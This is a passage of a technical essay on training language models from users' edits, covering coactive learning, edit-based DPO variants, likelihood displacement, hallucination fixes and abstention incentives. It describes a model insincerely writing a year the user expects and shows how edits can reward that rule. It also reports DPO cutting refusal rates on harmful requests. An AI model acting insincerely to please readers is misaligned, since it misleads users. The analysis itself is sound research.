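Suppose "I don't know" is the best answer to the library question, but readers never replace a draft with it. They only correct the year or leave it unchanged. The following derivation uses the paper's assumptions, but Misra and colleagues do not state its result.

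The probability of reaching the best answer from a draft that contains a year is zero, so γ<sub>min</sub> is zero for this question. The factor in the contraction lemma is then 1, and the lemma guarantees only that editing won't move the model further from the ideal.

The balance equation causes more trouble. Write *a* for "I don't know" and *y* for an answer with a year. Rearranged, the equation is:

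$$q(a \mid x, y)\,\pi_\star(y \mid x) = q(y \mid x, a)\,\pi_\star(a \mid x)$$

The left side is zero because nobody edits the date, *y*, into "I don't know", *a*. If readers who know the date sometimes make the opposite edit, then *q*(*y* | *x*, *a*) is positive, and the equation can hold only if π<sub>⋆</sub>(*a* | *x*) is zero, meaning the ideal model would never answer "I don't know". But the formula for the ideal model gives a positive probability to every answer the original model can write, so these editors violate the theory's assumptions. A developer who still trained on their edits would be using preference pairs in which "I don't know" is always the rejected answer.

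If readers never edit "I don't know" either, both sides are zero and the equation holds for any value of π<sub>⋆</sub>(*a* | *x*). The log contains no comparison between abstaining and answering, so preference pairs can't determine that value. Edit cost does determine it, but badly, because an unedited "I don't know" has an edit cost of zero whether it was justified or needless.

Real editors are probably less extreme, though a tiny γ<sub>min</sub> is not much better than zero. If one reader in a thousand replaces the draft with "I don't know", a hundred rounds of editing could still leave 90% of the distance. The guarantee is weak, but learning could be faster than it implies, because the lemma counts only direct jumps to the best answer and a series of smaller edits might also get there.

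### Learning from small improvements

Coactive learning is a theory of such series. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, consider a system that repeatedly proposes something, such as a list of search results, and a user who returns a somewhat better version. The user searches only some of the options and never has to find the best one. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, apply the idea to edited text, reasoning that an edit usually improves a text without making it ideal.

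The main condition is that each edit gains a fixed share α of what was there to gain. If *U* is the value of an answer to the user, *y* the draft, *ȳ* the edited text and *y*\* the best answer, then

$$U(\bar{y}) - U(y) \ge \alpha\,[\,U(y^*) - U(y)\,] - \xi$$

where ξ, the slack, measures how far an edit falls short of the condition. The learner assumes that value is a weighted sum of features of the answer. After each edit it shifts its weights towards the features of the edited text and away from those of the draft. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a limit on the average regret, which is how far the system's proposals fall short of the best answers over *T* rounds:

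$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{\bar{\xi}}{\alpha} + \frac{2R\,\lVert w_* \rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

Here ξ̄ is the average slack over the *T* rounds, *R* is a limit on the size of the feature values, and *w*\* is the user's true set of weights. The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, even if each edit achieves only a tenth of the possible improvement, but the first term shrinks only if the average slack does.

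So learning can still succeed when γ<sub>min</sub> is zero, as long as small edits keep improving the answer. That condition is plausible for style, but it can fail when a half-changed answer is worse than both the draft and the full replacement.

Suppose a model invents every fact in a longer draft: "The library opened in 1912. It moved to Mill Lane ten years later. The move doubled its shelf space." The best reply is "I have no information about this library", but the reader changes one sentence at a time. If the reader replaces the first sentence with "I don't know when the library opened", the next sentence is still "It moved to Mill Lane ten years later." The draft now combines an admission of ignorance with invented claims about the same library, so the reader may reasonably prefer the original.

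Suppose the reader values the draft at 4, every partly changed version at 2 and the full replacement at 10. No single-sentence edit improves the draft, so the reader leaves it alone and the learner's weights don't change. The condition requires a gain of 6α but the edit gains nothing, so the slack is 6α in each such round. Dividing the slack by α gives 6, which is the whole gap between the draft and the best answer. The theorem is therefore consistent with the model producing the same draft forever.

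The obstacle depends on how much the reader can change before submitting an edit. Someone rewriting a whole paragraph may pass through several awkward versions, but the log records only the finished text. A series of small edits may also avoid the obstacle. A reader who knows that the claims in a three-sentence answer are invented can delete the last sentence, then the middle one, and finally replace the first, improving the answer each time. But a reader who believes the claims would think each deletion made the answer worse.

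The learner may not need a series of small edits leading from a long invented answer to "I don't know". It generates each answer from its current weights, so it can make a larger change than any editor made. If readers replace one-sentence inventions with "I don't know", which is a small edit, the learner may come to favour admissions of ignorance in general and write one instead of the long answer.

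For that to happen at the right times, the learner needs a feature that separates invented answers from known ones. Coactive learning assumes the learner already has every feature the user cares about. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) drops this assumption and lets users supply critiques as well as improved versions. In the library case, a critique such as "You had no basis for that date" would name the missing feature, but the learner would still need a way to tell which of its other dates the critique applies to.

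## Does training on nearly identical texts help or hurt?

Minimal edits produce pairs of texts that are almost the same. If a reader changes only 1912 to 1923, the pair shows that the year was the problem. If the reader instead ranks two separately written answers, the better one may also be longer, friendlier or better organised, so it is unclear which difference mattered. But an edited pair provides no comparison of anything the two texts share, and some training methods work poorly when the texts are too similar.

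### Fewer explanations for a preference

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether training works better when the two texts in a preference pair differ in more focused ways. They had GPT-4-turbo revise the answers of a weaker model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to 32,000 prompts, and paired each draft with its revision. They called this method CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions). As a control, they paired the drafts with answers that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch. The preferred text came from the stronger model in both sets, but only the revisions were based on the drafts.

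Training on the revisions raised Llama's score of 41.45 on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, by up to 7.65 points. With the fresh answers, every method that used pairs lowered the score, and the largest gain was 2.45 points, from plain SFT. The revisions had a much smaller advantage on a later set of questions, where the largest gains were 5.95 points for revisions and 5.05 for fresh answers. These results are from the best of 18 checkpoints in each training run. The run that gained 7.65 points at its best checkpoint gained an average of 2.93 across all its checkpoints.

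The revisions were also fairly large. Turning a draft into its revision took 1,108 character changes on average, compared with 1,258 to turn one of Llama's own answers into another. The benefit may have come more from GPT-4-turbo making each change to improve the answer than from the differences being small.

The result also depended on the training method. On the same revised pairs, plain DPO gained at most 0.55 points on the first set of questions and lost 1.68 on average, though it gained up to 5.05 on the second. The 7.65-point gain came from anchored preference optimization (APO), which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed to control what happens to each text separately. With *g* again standing for an answer's gain in log-probability, the version they used here has the loss

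$$\mathcal{L} = -\sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_c)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_r)\big)$$

Unlike DPO's loss, this loss has a separate term for each answer, so it falls when the better answer becomes more probable or the worse one becomes less probable.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators compared pairs of long answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, highlighted spans they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons on a checklist. They marked 1,303 disliked spans in 277 answers. The Llama model then rewrote these spans one at a time from left to right, which produced a chain of versions for each answer. The annotators were therefore closer to critiquing spans than to editing them.

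The researchers trained the model on different pairs from these chains and compared the results using Elo ratings, a system from chess. On the usual scale, a model rated 169 points higher than another wins about 73% of their comparisons.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the gap to the best | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Final versions only (SFT) | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
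| Two ranked answers | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Draft and first rewrite | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Draft and final version | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Adjacent versions, 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Adjacent versions, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | best | 1629 |

Models trained on pairs of adjacent versions did better than models trained on rankings, but edit size wasn't the only difference between them. The rewrites drew on the annotators' reasons, and the models trained on them had first gone through SFT on the final versions. The rows with 277 pairs are a better test of edit size. Training on single rewrites gave a score of 1620 and training on the whole set of changes at once gave 1612, a difference well within the uncertainty.

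Variety seems to have mattered more. There were also 277 first rewrites, and they were also single-span changes, but they always changed the first span an annotator disliked. They scored 95 points lower than a sample from the whole chain in the human ratings, and 167 points lower in the model's ratings. The model's ratings are more informative here because they use 2,898 comparisons, while the human ratings use only 263.

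Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of answers, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for ranking alone. Editing by hand might take longer still, because these annotators didn't have to write replacements. The checklist also limits what the study can show about honesty. Annotators could tick a box to praise a span for acknowledging uncertainty, but no box covered claiming to know too much, so they had to put that complaint under "Other".

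Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) later varied the size of the edit directly in *Projected Distillation*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on school maths problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts. A stronger model corrected the failed attempts with minimal edits or with one of two larger kinds of rewrite, and the researchers checked that every correction reached the right answer. After training on minimal edits, the model solved 56% of the hard problems. After training on the larger rewrites, it solved about half as many. Its score on other problems from the same benchmark fell from about 96% before training to 92% after minimal edits and 81% after the largest rewrites.

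Their explanation is that a correction close to the draft is already fairly probable under the model, so learning it interferes less with the model's existing abilities. A close correction also makes the reason for a preference clearer, which is a separate advantage. Both advantages depend on there being a good answer near the draft, as there often is for a maths solution with one wrong step.

### How both texts can become less probable

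The probability of the better answer often falls during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, and in *Unintentional Unalignment* they examined which other answers gain the lost probability.

In their simplest test, a model had to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement. They trained it on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". In the small model OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

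The cause lies in how a model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector *h*, a long list of numbers, and has another vector *W*<sub>z</sub> for each token *z*. The token's score is the product of the two, and a higher score means a higher probability. Training on the pair moves *h* in the direction *W*<sub>No</sub> − *W*<sub>Never</sub>, so the score of any other token changes in proportion to

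$$W_z \cdot (W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}})$$

"No" and "Never" are both negative, so the subtraction can cancel the negative meaning or reverse it. For example, suppose the vectors have only two components, negativity and plainness, and "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1). Moving *h* by that amount adds 2 to the score of "Yes", subtracts 2 from the score of "Never" and leaves the score of "No" unchanged. If the model began with probabilities of 85% for "No", 10% for "Yes" and 5% for "Never", it ends with about 53%, 46% and less than 1%. The loss has fallen because "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", but the model is now far more likely to say "Yes".

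Real models have thousands of components, and training also changes the token vectors, so it is hard to predict where the probability will go. Displacement can also be harmless. When Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer "Yes" to "No", probability moved to variants such as a lower-case "yes".

The same thing happened when they tried to make models refuse harmful requests more often. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model and marked a refusal as better than a harmful answer. If both answers were refusals or both were harmful, a reward model chose between them. The models were already fairly cautious, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models showed similar drops on held-out requests.

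This is not direct evidence about minimal edits, because the model wrote the two refusals separately. They meant much the same thing but could differ in most of their words. In tests on ordinary preference data, edit distance also failed to predict which pairs caused displacement. A measure based on the model's internal vectors, the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity), predicted it well:

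$$\mathrm{CHES} = S(y_c)\cdot S(y_r) - \lVert S(y_c)\rVert^2$$

*S* is the sum of the internal vectors at each position in an answer, and a higher score predicts more displacement. The formula helps explain why edit distance predicts displacement poorly. Identical texts score zero, but different texts score below zero if their sums have equal magnitude, and a much longer worse answer can push the score well above zero. In the examples that Razin and colleagues inspected, the worse answer was often longer in high-scoring pairs. Deleting unsupported claims also makes the better text shorter, so it could risk more displacement than changing a year, though they did not test edits.

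In the refusal experiment, the researchers solved the problem by adjusting the score for length and training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to score lower than pairs in which both responses were of the same kind. DPO on this small set raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss on all the data did. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell when more were kept. This filtering may be difficult to apply to an edit log, since readers who mostly make small changes will supply few pairs with such a clear contrast.

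### Keeping the edited text probable

Human corrections of machine translations provide more direct evidence. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 7,000 English–German examples. SFT on the corrected translations also made the uncorrected ones more probable, even though they were never in the training data. A DPO-like method, which aims for a fixed gap between the two versions, made both less probable. SFT followed by the DPO-like method gave better results, making the corrected translations more probable while keeping the uncorrected ones near or below their starting probability.

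The untrained model gave the corrected translation the higher probability in 57.8% of test pairs. This rose to 61.7% after SFT, 68.3% after preference training and 69.9% after both. The combination also scored best on automatic measures of translation quality. So changing one text's probability did move a similar text's probability in the same direction, but combining the two methods largely solved the problem.

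Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, explain the upward pull by the words that the two texts have in common. Making an edited text more probable means making its opening more probable, and the draft usually has the same opening. Their remedy gives each text its own term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\, g(\text{edited})\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\beta\, g(\text{draft})\big)$$

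The idea is similar to APO's. Training an eight-billion-parameter model with a variant of this loss on 4,000 minimally corrected maths answers raised its accuracy by an average of 6.2% across maths and other tasks.

Deshmukh and colleagues found that applying DPO only to the words that changed was not enough. On its own, it achieved 73% of what their full method did on the hard maths problems, compared with 78% for ordinary DPO. When they added SFT on the model's own correct answers, DPO on the changed words reached 100% and DPO on the whole text reached 92%. DPO on only the changed words therefore needs something else to keep correct answers probable.

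Other remedies penalise the rejected text less. *DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies the rejected text's term in the loss by a factor between 0 and 1. *GAW-PO* (2026) adjusts the penalty token by token, reducing it where penalising a rejected token would interfere with the preferred behaviour. This suits edits, because they leave most of the draft's words in place.

A developer therefore shouldn't assume that plain DPO is safe for an edit log. CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO on their stepwise rewrites could make the model degenerate completely, and they used a version of APO instead. These failures come from the training method, so a better method can avoid them, but changing the loss can't supply comparisons that the editors never made.

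### Features that nobody edits

Researchers faced this problem with text classifiers before people began training chatbots on edits. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked people to edit texts just enough to change the correct label. The edited texts, known as counterfactually augmented data, should stop a classifier from relying on irrelevant words, since those words stay the same while the label changes.

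One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier trained on 1,670 original examples and 6,600 edited ones scored 67.1% on edited test examples. One trained on the same number of unedited examples scored 55.4%, and even one trained on 500,000 scored only 64.3%. But on ordinary test examples, the classifier trained with edited data scored 73.5%, while the one trained on the same amount of unedited data scored 77.8%.

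Joshi and He (2021) showed in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that a classifier can also learn to ignore words that matter. For example, the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from a description of two children eating pizza. An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears in both a true and a false example, so it looks irrelevant. If another editor changed "two" to "three" instead, a classifier that had learned to look only at the verb would miss the error.

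A proof for a simple linear classifier shows that, under certain assumptions, training on edits gives a larger error than training without them if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal. Experiments with neural networks showed the same pattern. A network trained on examples that people had edited by inserting words scored 79% on new insertions, but 55% on examples edited by adding or removing a negation. A network trained on ordinary data scored 69% on those negation examples.

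Edits can also introduce misleading patterns. People often made a sentence false by adding a word such as "not", so networks trained on the edits relied more on negation words. They scored 50% on a test designed to detect this reliance, while networks trained on ordinary data scored 58%. Similarly, if editors always expressed doubt with the same phrase, a model might learn to use the phrase without learning when doubt is appropriate.

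Edited data also helped less as other data improved. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data. In Joshi and He's tests on a different dataset, edits slightly helped BERT, an early language model, but hurt RoBERTa, which had trained on more text. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without them. Current models are far larger, so these figures are weak evidence of the effect's size today.

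The closest equivalent in chatbot training is a reward model, which learns to judge answers much as a classifier does. Suppose it values an answer by adding up weighted features, such as whether the year is right and whether the answer admits a lack of sources. Its training loss on an edited pair depends on the difference:

$$w \cdot \big[\phi(\text{edited}) - \phi(\text{draft})\big]$$

where φ lists the features and *w* their weights. If readers only correct years, the feature for admitting a lack of sources is the same in both texts. Its difference is zero, and its weight doesn't change.

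This is less harmful than what happened to the classifiers. They were trained on individually labelled texts, so an unedited feature appeared equally often with both labels and training pushed its weight towards zero. Training on pairs doesn't directly change that weight, although it may still shift in a neural network because features share parameters.

Using a wider variety of edits helped classifiers. Joshi and He kept the number of training examples at 1,400 and found that accuracy on a different dataset rose as they included more types of edit. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) found that larger, looser machine-made edits sometimes trained sentiment classifiers better than people's minimal edits did. For the library question, the log would need some pairs in which the edited text includes an admission that the model has no source, as well as pairs that correct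 the year.

Nearly identical texts can also reveal such gaps. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests preference models on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, such as the amount of jargon, and compares the models' choices with people's. A developer could do the same with two copies of the library answer, one of which adds "but I have no source for that date". If the date is a guess and the reward model scores the copy without those words higher, it has not learned what was missing from the log of corrections.

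## Does correcting a wrong fact teach honesty or guessing?

The best evidence that small corrections reduce false statements comes from models that describe pictures. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, collected answers from a model called Muffin to 1,400 prompts about images and asked annotators to correct whatever the image didn't support. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, such as a chair that wasn't there. Most of the others concerned positions, numbers and attributes.

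The researchers then trained Muffin with a variant of DPO that gives extra weight to the corrected words. Plain DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. The variant takes a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected}} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big]$$

*N* is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected tokens. γ was 5, so if each of the eight words in the library sentence were one token, the year would get 5/12 of the weight instead of 1/8.

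Human judges checked each version's answers to 146 test questions:

| Version of the model | Answers with any false statement | Answers with a false claim about objects |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7% | 33.6% |
| Extra question-answering data, no edits | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| Edits with plain DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% |
| Edits with weighted DPO | 55.5% | 21.9% |

The paper's headline 34.8% reduction is in false claims about objects. Half of the fall in the first column came from extra training on VQAv2, a collection of short human answers to questions about images. But that training did not reduce false claims about objects, which fell by about a third only when the researchers added the edits. The weighting mattered less, since its two-point advantage over plain DPO is three answers out of 146 and could be chance.

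It is less clear that the model stopped guessing. Models often mention objects that are typical of a scene, such as a person on a street, whether or not they are in the picture. Yu and colleagues measured how much more often models falsely mentioned common objects in scenes where those objects are typical. The increase was 1.7 percentage points for their model and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5, another open model, and they conclude that their model resists this kind of guessing better. But their model also made far fewer false mentions to begin with. Averaged over the four scenes tested, its rate rose from 3.9% to 5.6%, while LLaVA-1.5's rose from 21.8% to 31.0%. Both are increases of about 43%, so the false mentions that remained were as closely tied to the scene as LLaVA-1.5's.

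Annotators may not need to supply the right answer. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had people mark spans of 16,000 image descriptions as accurate or inaccurate, without correcting the errors. Training then made the accurate spans more probable and the inaccurate ones less so. In tests on 50 images, the inaccurate share of the text fell from 29% to 17%. The researchers noticed that the descriptions also became slightly more generic.

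### Fewer false statements by saying less

A model can avoid false statements by saying less. Yu and colleagues' model doesn't seem to have done this, since its informativeness score rose from 33.4 to 40.0 on one test. On another test, though, its score for detailed descriptions fell from 79.7 to 75.3.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, found a much stronger effect in reinforcement learning. When they gave each answer a single reward that penalised false mentions of objects, the rate of false mentions fell to 4%, but the descriptions also covered far fewer of the objects in the image. The number of facts in a detailed description fell from about 42 to 32 with GRPO and 24 with DAPO, two widely used training methods. One false clause lowers the reward for the whole answer, so training also discourages the true clauses around it.

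Their solution was to score each part of a sentence separately. A part that mentions any false object gets a penalty, a part that mentions a new and correct object gets a reward, and a part that mentions no objects gets a small penalty. Coverage rose from 50.5% to 69.6% of the objects present, and false mentions fell from 11.8% to 9.4%. The small penalty prevents empty descriptions, but it would presumably also discourage a remark like "I can't make out what is on the shelf".

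This is an argument for local feedback, but minimal edits don't guarantee the same result, even though they are local. Long and colleagues' comparison includes a method from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), in which a stronger model corrects each answer with minimal changes. A model trained this way scored 53.9 on a combined measure of accuracy and coverage, down from 64.2 before training. Given the formula for this measure, the model must have covered fewer objects than before unless at least 42% of its mentions were false.

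### When the editor knows more than the model

In *RLHF-V*, the model's input includes the image that justifies each correction. If an annotator changes "two dogs" to "one dog", the model can learn to use the image more carefully. But the reader who changes the library's date from 1912 to 1923 relied on a town history that isn't in the model's input. If the model never learned the date, it can memorise this correction, but it can't learn from it how to get the next library's date right. Many such corrections can teach it to state a year even when it hasn't learned the right one.

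Even an image in the prompt is not enough if the model can't make out what the text describes. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 descriptions by GPT-4V, which perceived more detail than their model could. The model then mentioned many more objects, and 45.2% of its answers contained a false claim about objects, compared with 33.6% for Muffin. GPT-4V wrote the descriptions from scratch, so this didn't test edits, but it shows that a model can learn to copy a level of detail without learning to get the details right.

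Some factual corrections do concern things the model has learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by how well PaLM 2-S, a Google model, knew the answers. They prompted it with ten sets of examples, collected 17 answers per set, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. The most useful facts for fine-tuning were those for which the model's top answer was right with some sets and wrong with others. Training on these led to 43.6% accuracy on new questions, compared with 40.5% after training on facts it always got right. Correcting an error about a partly known fact may therefore help the model use what it has learned.

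Corrections over-represent facts the model doesn't know, because editors correct wrong answers. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, 36% of facts were unknown to the model. For another 17%, the model's top answer was always wrong but a random sample was sometimes right, and for another 23%, the top answer was right only sometimes. If an editor corrected every wrong top answer, and the top answer was wrong half the time in the last group, about 56% of the corrections would supply a fact the model doesn't know.

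DPO only partly protects against teaching the model to guess. A pair that differs only in the year doesn't directly reward stating a year. But *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* argues that the model learns almost nothing from DPO when it assigns the preferred answer a very low probability, and recommends fine-tuning on the corrected text first. That is reasonable when the image supports the correction, but in the library example it would train the model to imitate an unsupported date.

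### What training on unknown facts does

Gekhman and colleagues trained the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped early, when it had learned few of them, but a lot of harm if training continued. In a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on other facts it had originally known well fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% once it had memorised the training set. Training on unknown facts also reduced accuracy on types of question that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to give answers that its knowledge didn't support.

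In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the damage in newer models but explained it differently. Training on equal numbers of known and unknown facts lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak. They then invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. A million facts about places with realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million about places with codes reduced it by no more than 4. If the model were just learning to guess, both should have done similar damage. Instead, the new facts seem to have interfered with stored facts about similar names.

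This kind of damage is largely avoidable. When Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, accuracy on known facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

However, these results concern questions that the model could already answer. They don't show what it does with questions it can't answer, which matter more for honesty. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested those directly. Their hypothesis was that a model learns one default response for all unfamiliar questions, a "blind guess" that fits the unfamiliar training examples as well as possible:

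$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the training answer to question *i*, and *P* is the same distribution for every question. If the training answers are corrected opening dates for obscure libraries, the best blind guess is a confident sentence that gives a plausible year.

Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while those to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On new questions, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C as the subject became less familiar. The researchers then used trivia questions with written answers. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer the unfamiliar questions with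 "I don't know" gave that answer more often as the questions became less familiar. When the researchers instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to training questions at random, the model's use of the phrase no longer depended on whether the question was familiar.

The random assignment resembles editing by someone who doesn't know what the model knows. Editors who sometimes write "I don't know" can lead the model to say it more often, but no more accurately.

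Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide the closest recent test, because they changed individual claims inside ordinary long answers. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on three versions of the same data. Each had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals to answer, and only the mix of known and unknown claims in the answers was meant to vary. The model then wrote biographies of 500 people:

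| Share of known claims in training | Biographies declined | Claims supported in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first declined often. Kang and colleagues' results suggest this is because a model's lack of knowledge no longer predicts a refusal when the other training answers also contain unknown claims. Training on half unknown claims did about as much harm as training on all unknown claims, so removing only some of the unsupported corrections from an edit log may not help much. The first model also made far fewer supported claims, 2,679 against 4,268 for the second, so part of its improvement came from saying less. The answers in the third version contained somewhat fewer claims, which the researchers couldn't control.

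Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) similarly found that unfamiliar knowledge in training answers makes models more informative but less truthful. According to *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, even true facts that the model has seen can do harm if they are little known, because the model may learn to ignore the name in the question and give a generic plausible answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also describes a finding that newly learned answers become more probable in unrelated contexts, so a model taught 1923 might start giving that year for other libraries.

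None of these experiments used human edits of a model's own drafts. Jeong and colleagues' work on clinical notes comes closest, and there fine-tuning on unsupported edits made summaries less accurate. Still, the experiments together make it likely that a model trained to imitate corrections it can't support will learn to guess, even when every correction is true.

### The same text from different beliefs

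Matching corrections to the model's knowledge would address guessing, but honesty also depends on whether a statement matches the model's belief. Suppose two models both write that the library opened in 1912. One is sincere but mistaken, because it learned that year from a guidebook with a misprint. The other learned 1923 but insincerely writes 1912 because the user mentioned that year earlier. A reader with the town history changes both drafts to 1923, and the two edit records are identical.

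In Misra and colleagues' theory, the user's edit depends only on the prompt and the draft, so it adds no information about the model's belief beyond what they contain. The prompt and draft may still offer a clue, since a reader can reasonably suspect that any exact date for an obscure library is a guess.

Training on the edit may still improve both models. The second would become more likely to write the year it had learned. But the edit fits "write what you believe" and "write what the reader will accept" equally well. The two rules lead to different answers only when the reader is wrong or can't check.

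In those cases, edits can favour the insincere rule. Suppose a model has learned the right answers to 100 questions, and the reader is wrong about five of them. If the model writes what it believes, the reader makes five edits, each of which replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The reader makes no edits if the model insincerely writes what the reader expects.

Rankings, critiques and scores have the same weakness if the people giving them see only the text. The mistaken reader would rank the false answer first, give the true one a thumbs down, or criticize the correct date as wrong. A reward model can add another error. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on another system's answers overrated unfamiliar claims, probably because its training data gave high rewards to claims it could not check. When they trained it on samples from the same base model instead, the overrating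 largely stopped, and reinforcement learning with it produced more accurate biographies.

### Could repeated samples or internals supply the belief?

Before deciding how to use an edit, developers can ask the model the same question many times, worded in different ways. If the model often answers 1923, its own knowledge supports the correction. If it names a different year each time, they can remove the date or replace it with a statement that the model doesn't know.

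Becker and colleagues automated a version of this. For each claim in a training answer, another model wrote five questions, and the model they were about to train answered each question twice. They kept the claim if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. In biographies, this raised the share of supported claims from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the model declined to write about 252 people, up from 4. It also declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

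The test has to be strict. Suppose a model with no information spreads its guesses evenly over 50 years, including 1923, the correct one. Gekhman and colleagues' procedure includes 160 random samples, so there is a 96% chance that at least one gives 1923. The procedure would then class the date as weakly known. Becker and colleagues' rule would almost always reject the date, because the other guesses contradict it. But neither procedure can detect a model that always guesses the same year and happens to be right.

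Simply training a model on its own answers doesn't solve the problem, because those answers contain guesses too. When Becker and colleagues tried this, 34.0% of claims in biographies were supported, slightly lower than with human answers. Edit logs have the same problem, since most of an edited text is usually the model's own wording.

Repeated samples can also miss knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues cite several studies in which models gave a wrong answer although their internal activity contained information about the right one. A developer who could read that information would know that it supported a correction to 1923, even if the model never wrote 1923. Reading it might also expose the insincere model in the earlier example, which had learned 1923 but wrote 1912.

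It is hard to check whether a reading of what a model knows is right because, as Gekhman and colleagues note, nobody has a ground truth for it. They could test their categories only indirectly, by showing that the model still got almost all the "unknown" facts wrong after fine-tuning. That check works for missing knowledge, but it wouldn't work for a model that knows the date and gives the same false one every time, because repeated sampling would make the false date look like its belief.

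## Can edits teach a model to say it does not know, or to decline a task?

Suppose a developer wants a model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know, and trains it to keep the number of token edits low. The model writes a 40-token answer about the library in which only the year, a single token, is in doubt. The year is right with probability *p*, and an editor who has the town history corrects it when it is wrong, so the answer needs 1 − *p* edits on average. If the model instead writes "I don't know", which takes four tokens, the same editor replaces those four tokens and inserts 36 more to give the full answer, for a total of 40 edits.

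Abstaining incurs a larger penalty than guessing at every value of *p*, because even a model that always gets the year wrong receives a penalty of only 1 for inventing a year. Shorter answers narrow the gap but don't close it. If the whole answer is the single token "1923", the penalty is 1 for a wrong year and 4 for "I don't know".

The result depends on the editor, though. The table gives average costs for five kinds of editor. An abstention is needless if the model would have answered correctly.

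| What the editor does | Cost of answering | Cost of abstaining | When abstaining is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the year and fills in missing answers | 1 − *p* | 40 | Never |
| Doesn't know the year and changes nothing | 0 | 0 | Never (they tie) |
| Discards wrong answers and writes new ones | 40(1 − *p*) | 40 | Never |
| Replaces wrong answers with "I don't know" and needless abstentions with answers | 40(1 − *p*) | 40*p* | When *p* is below 1/2 |
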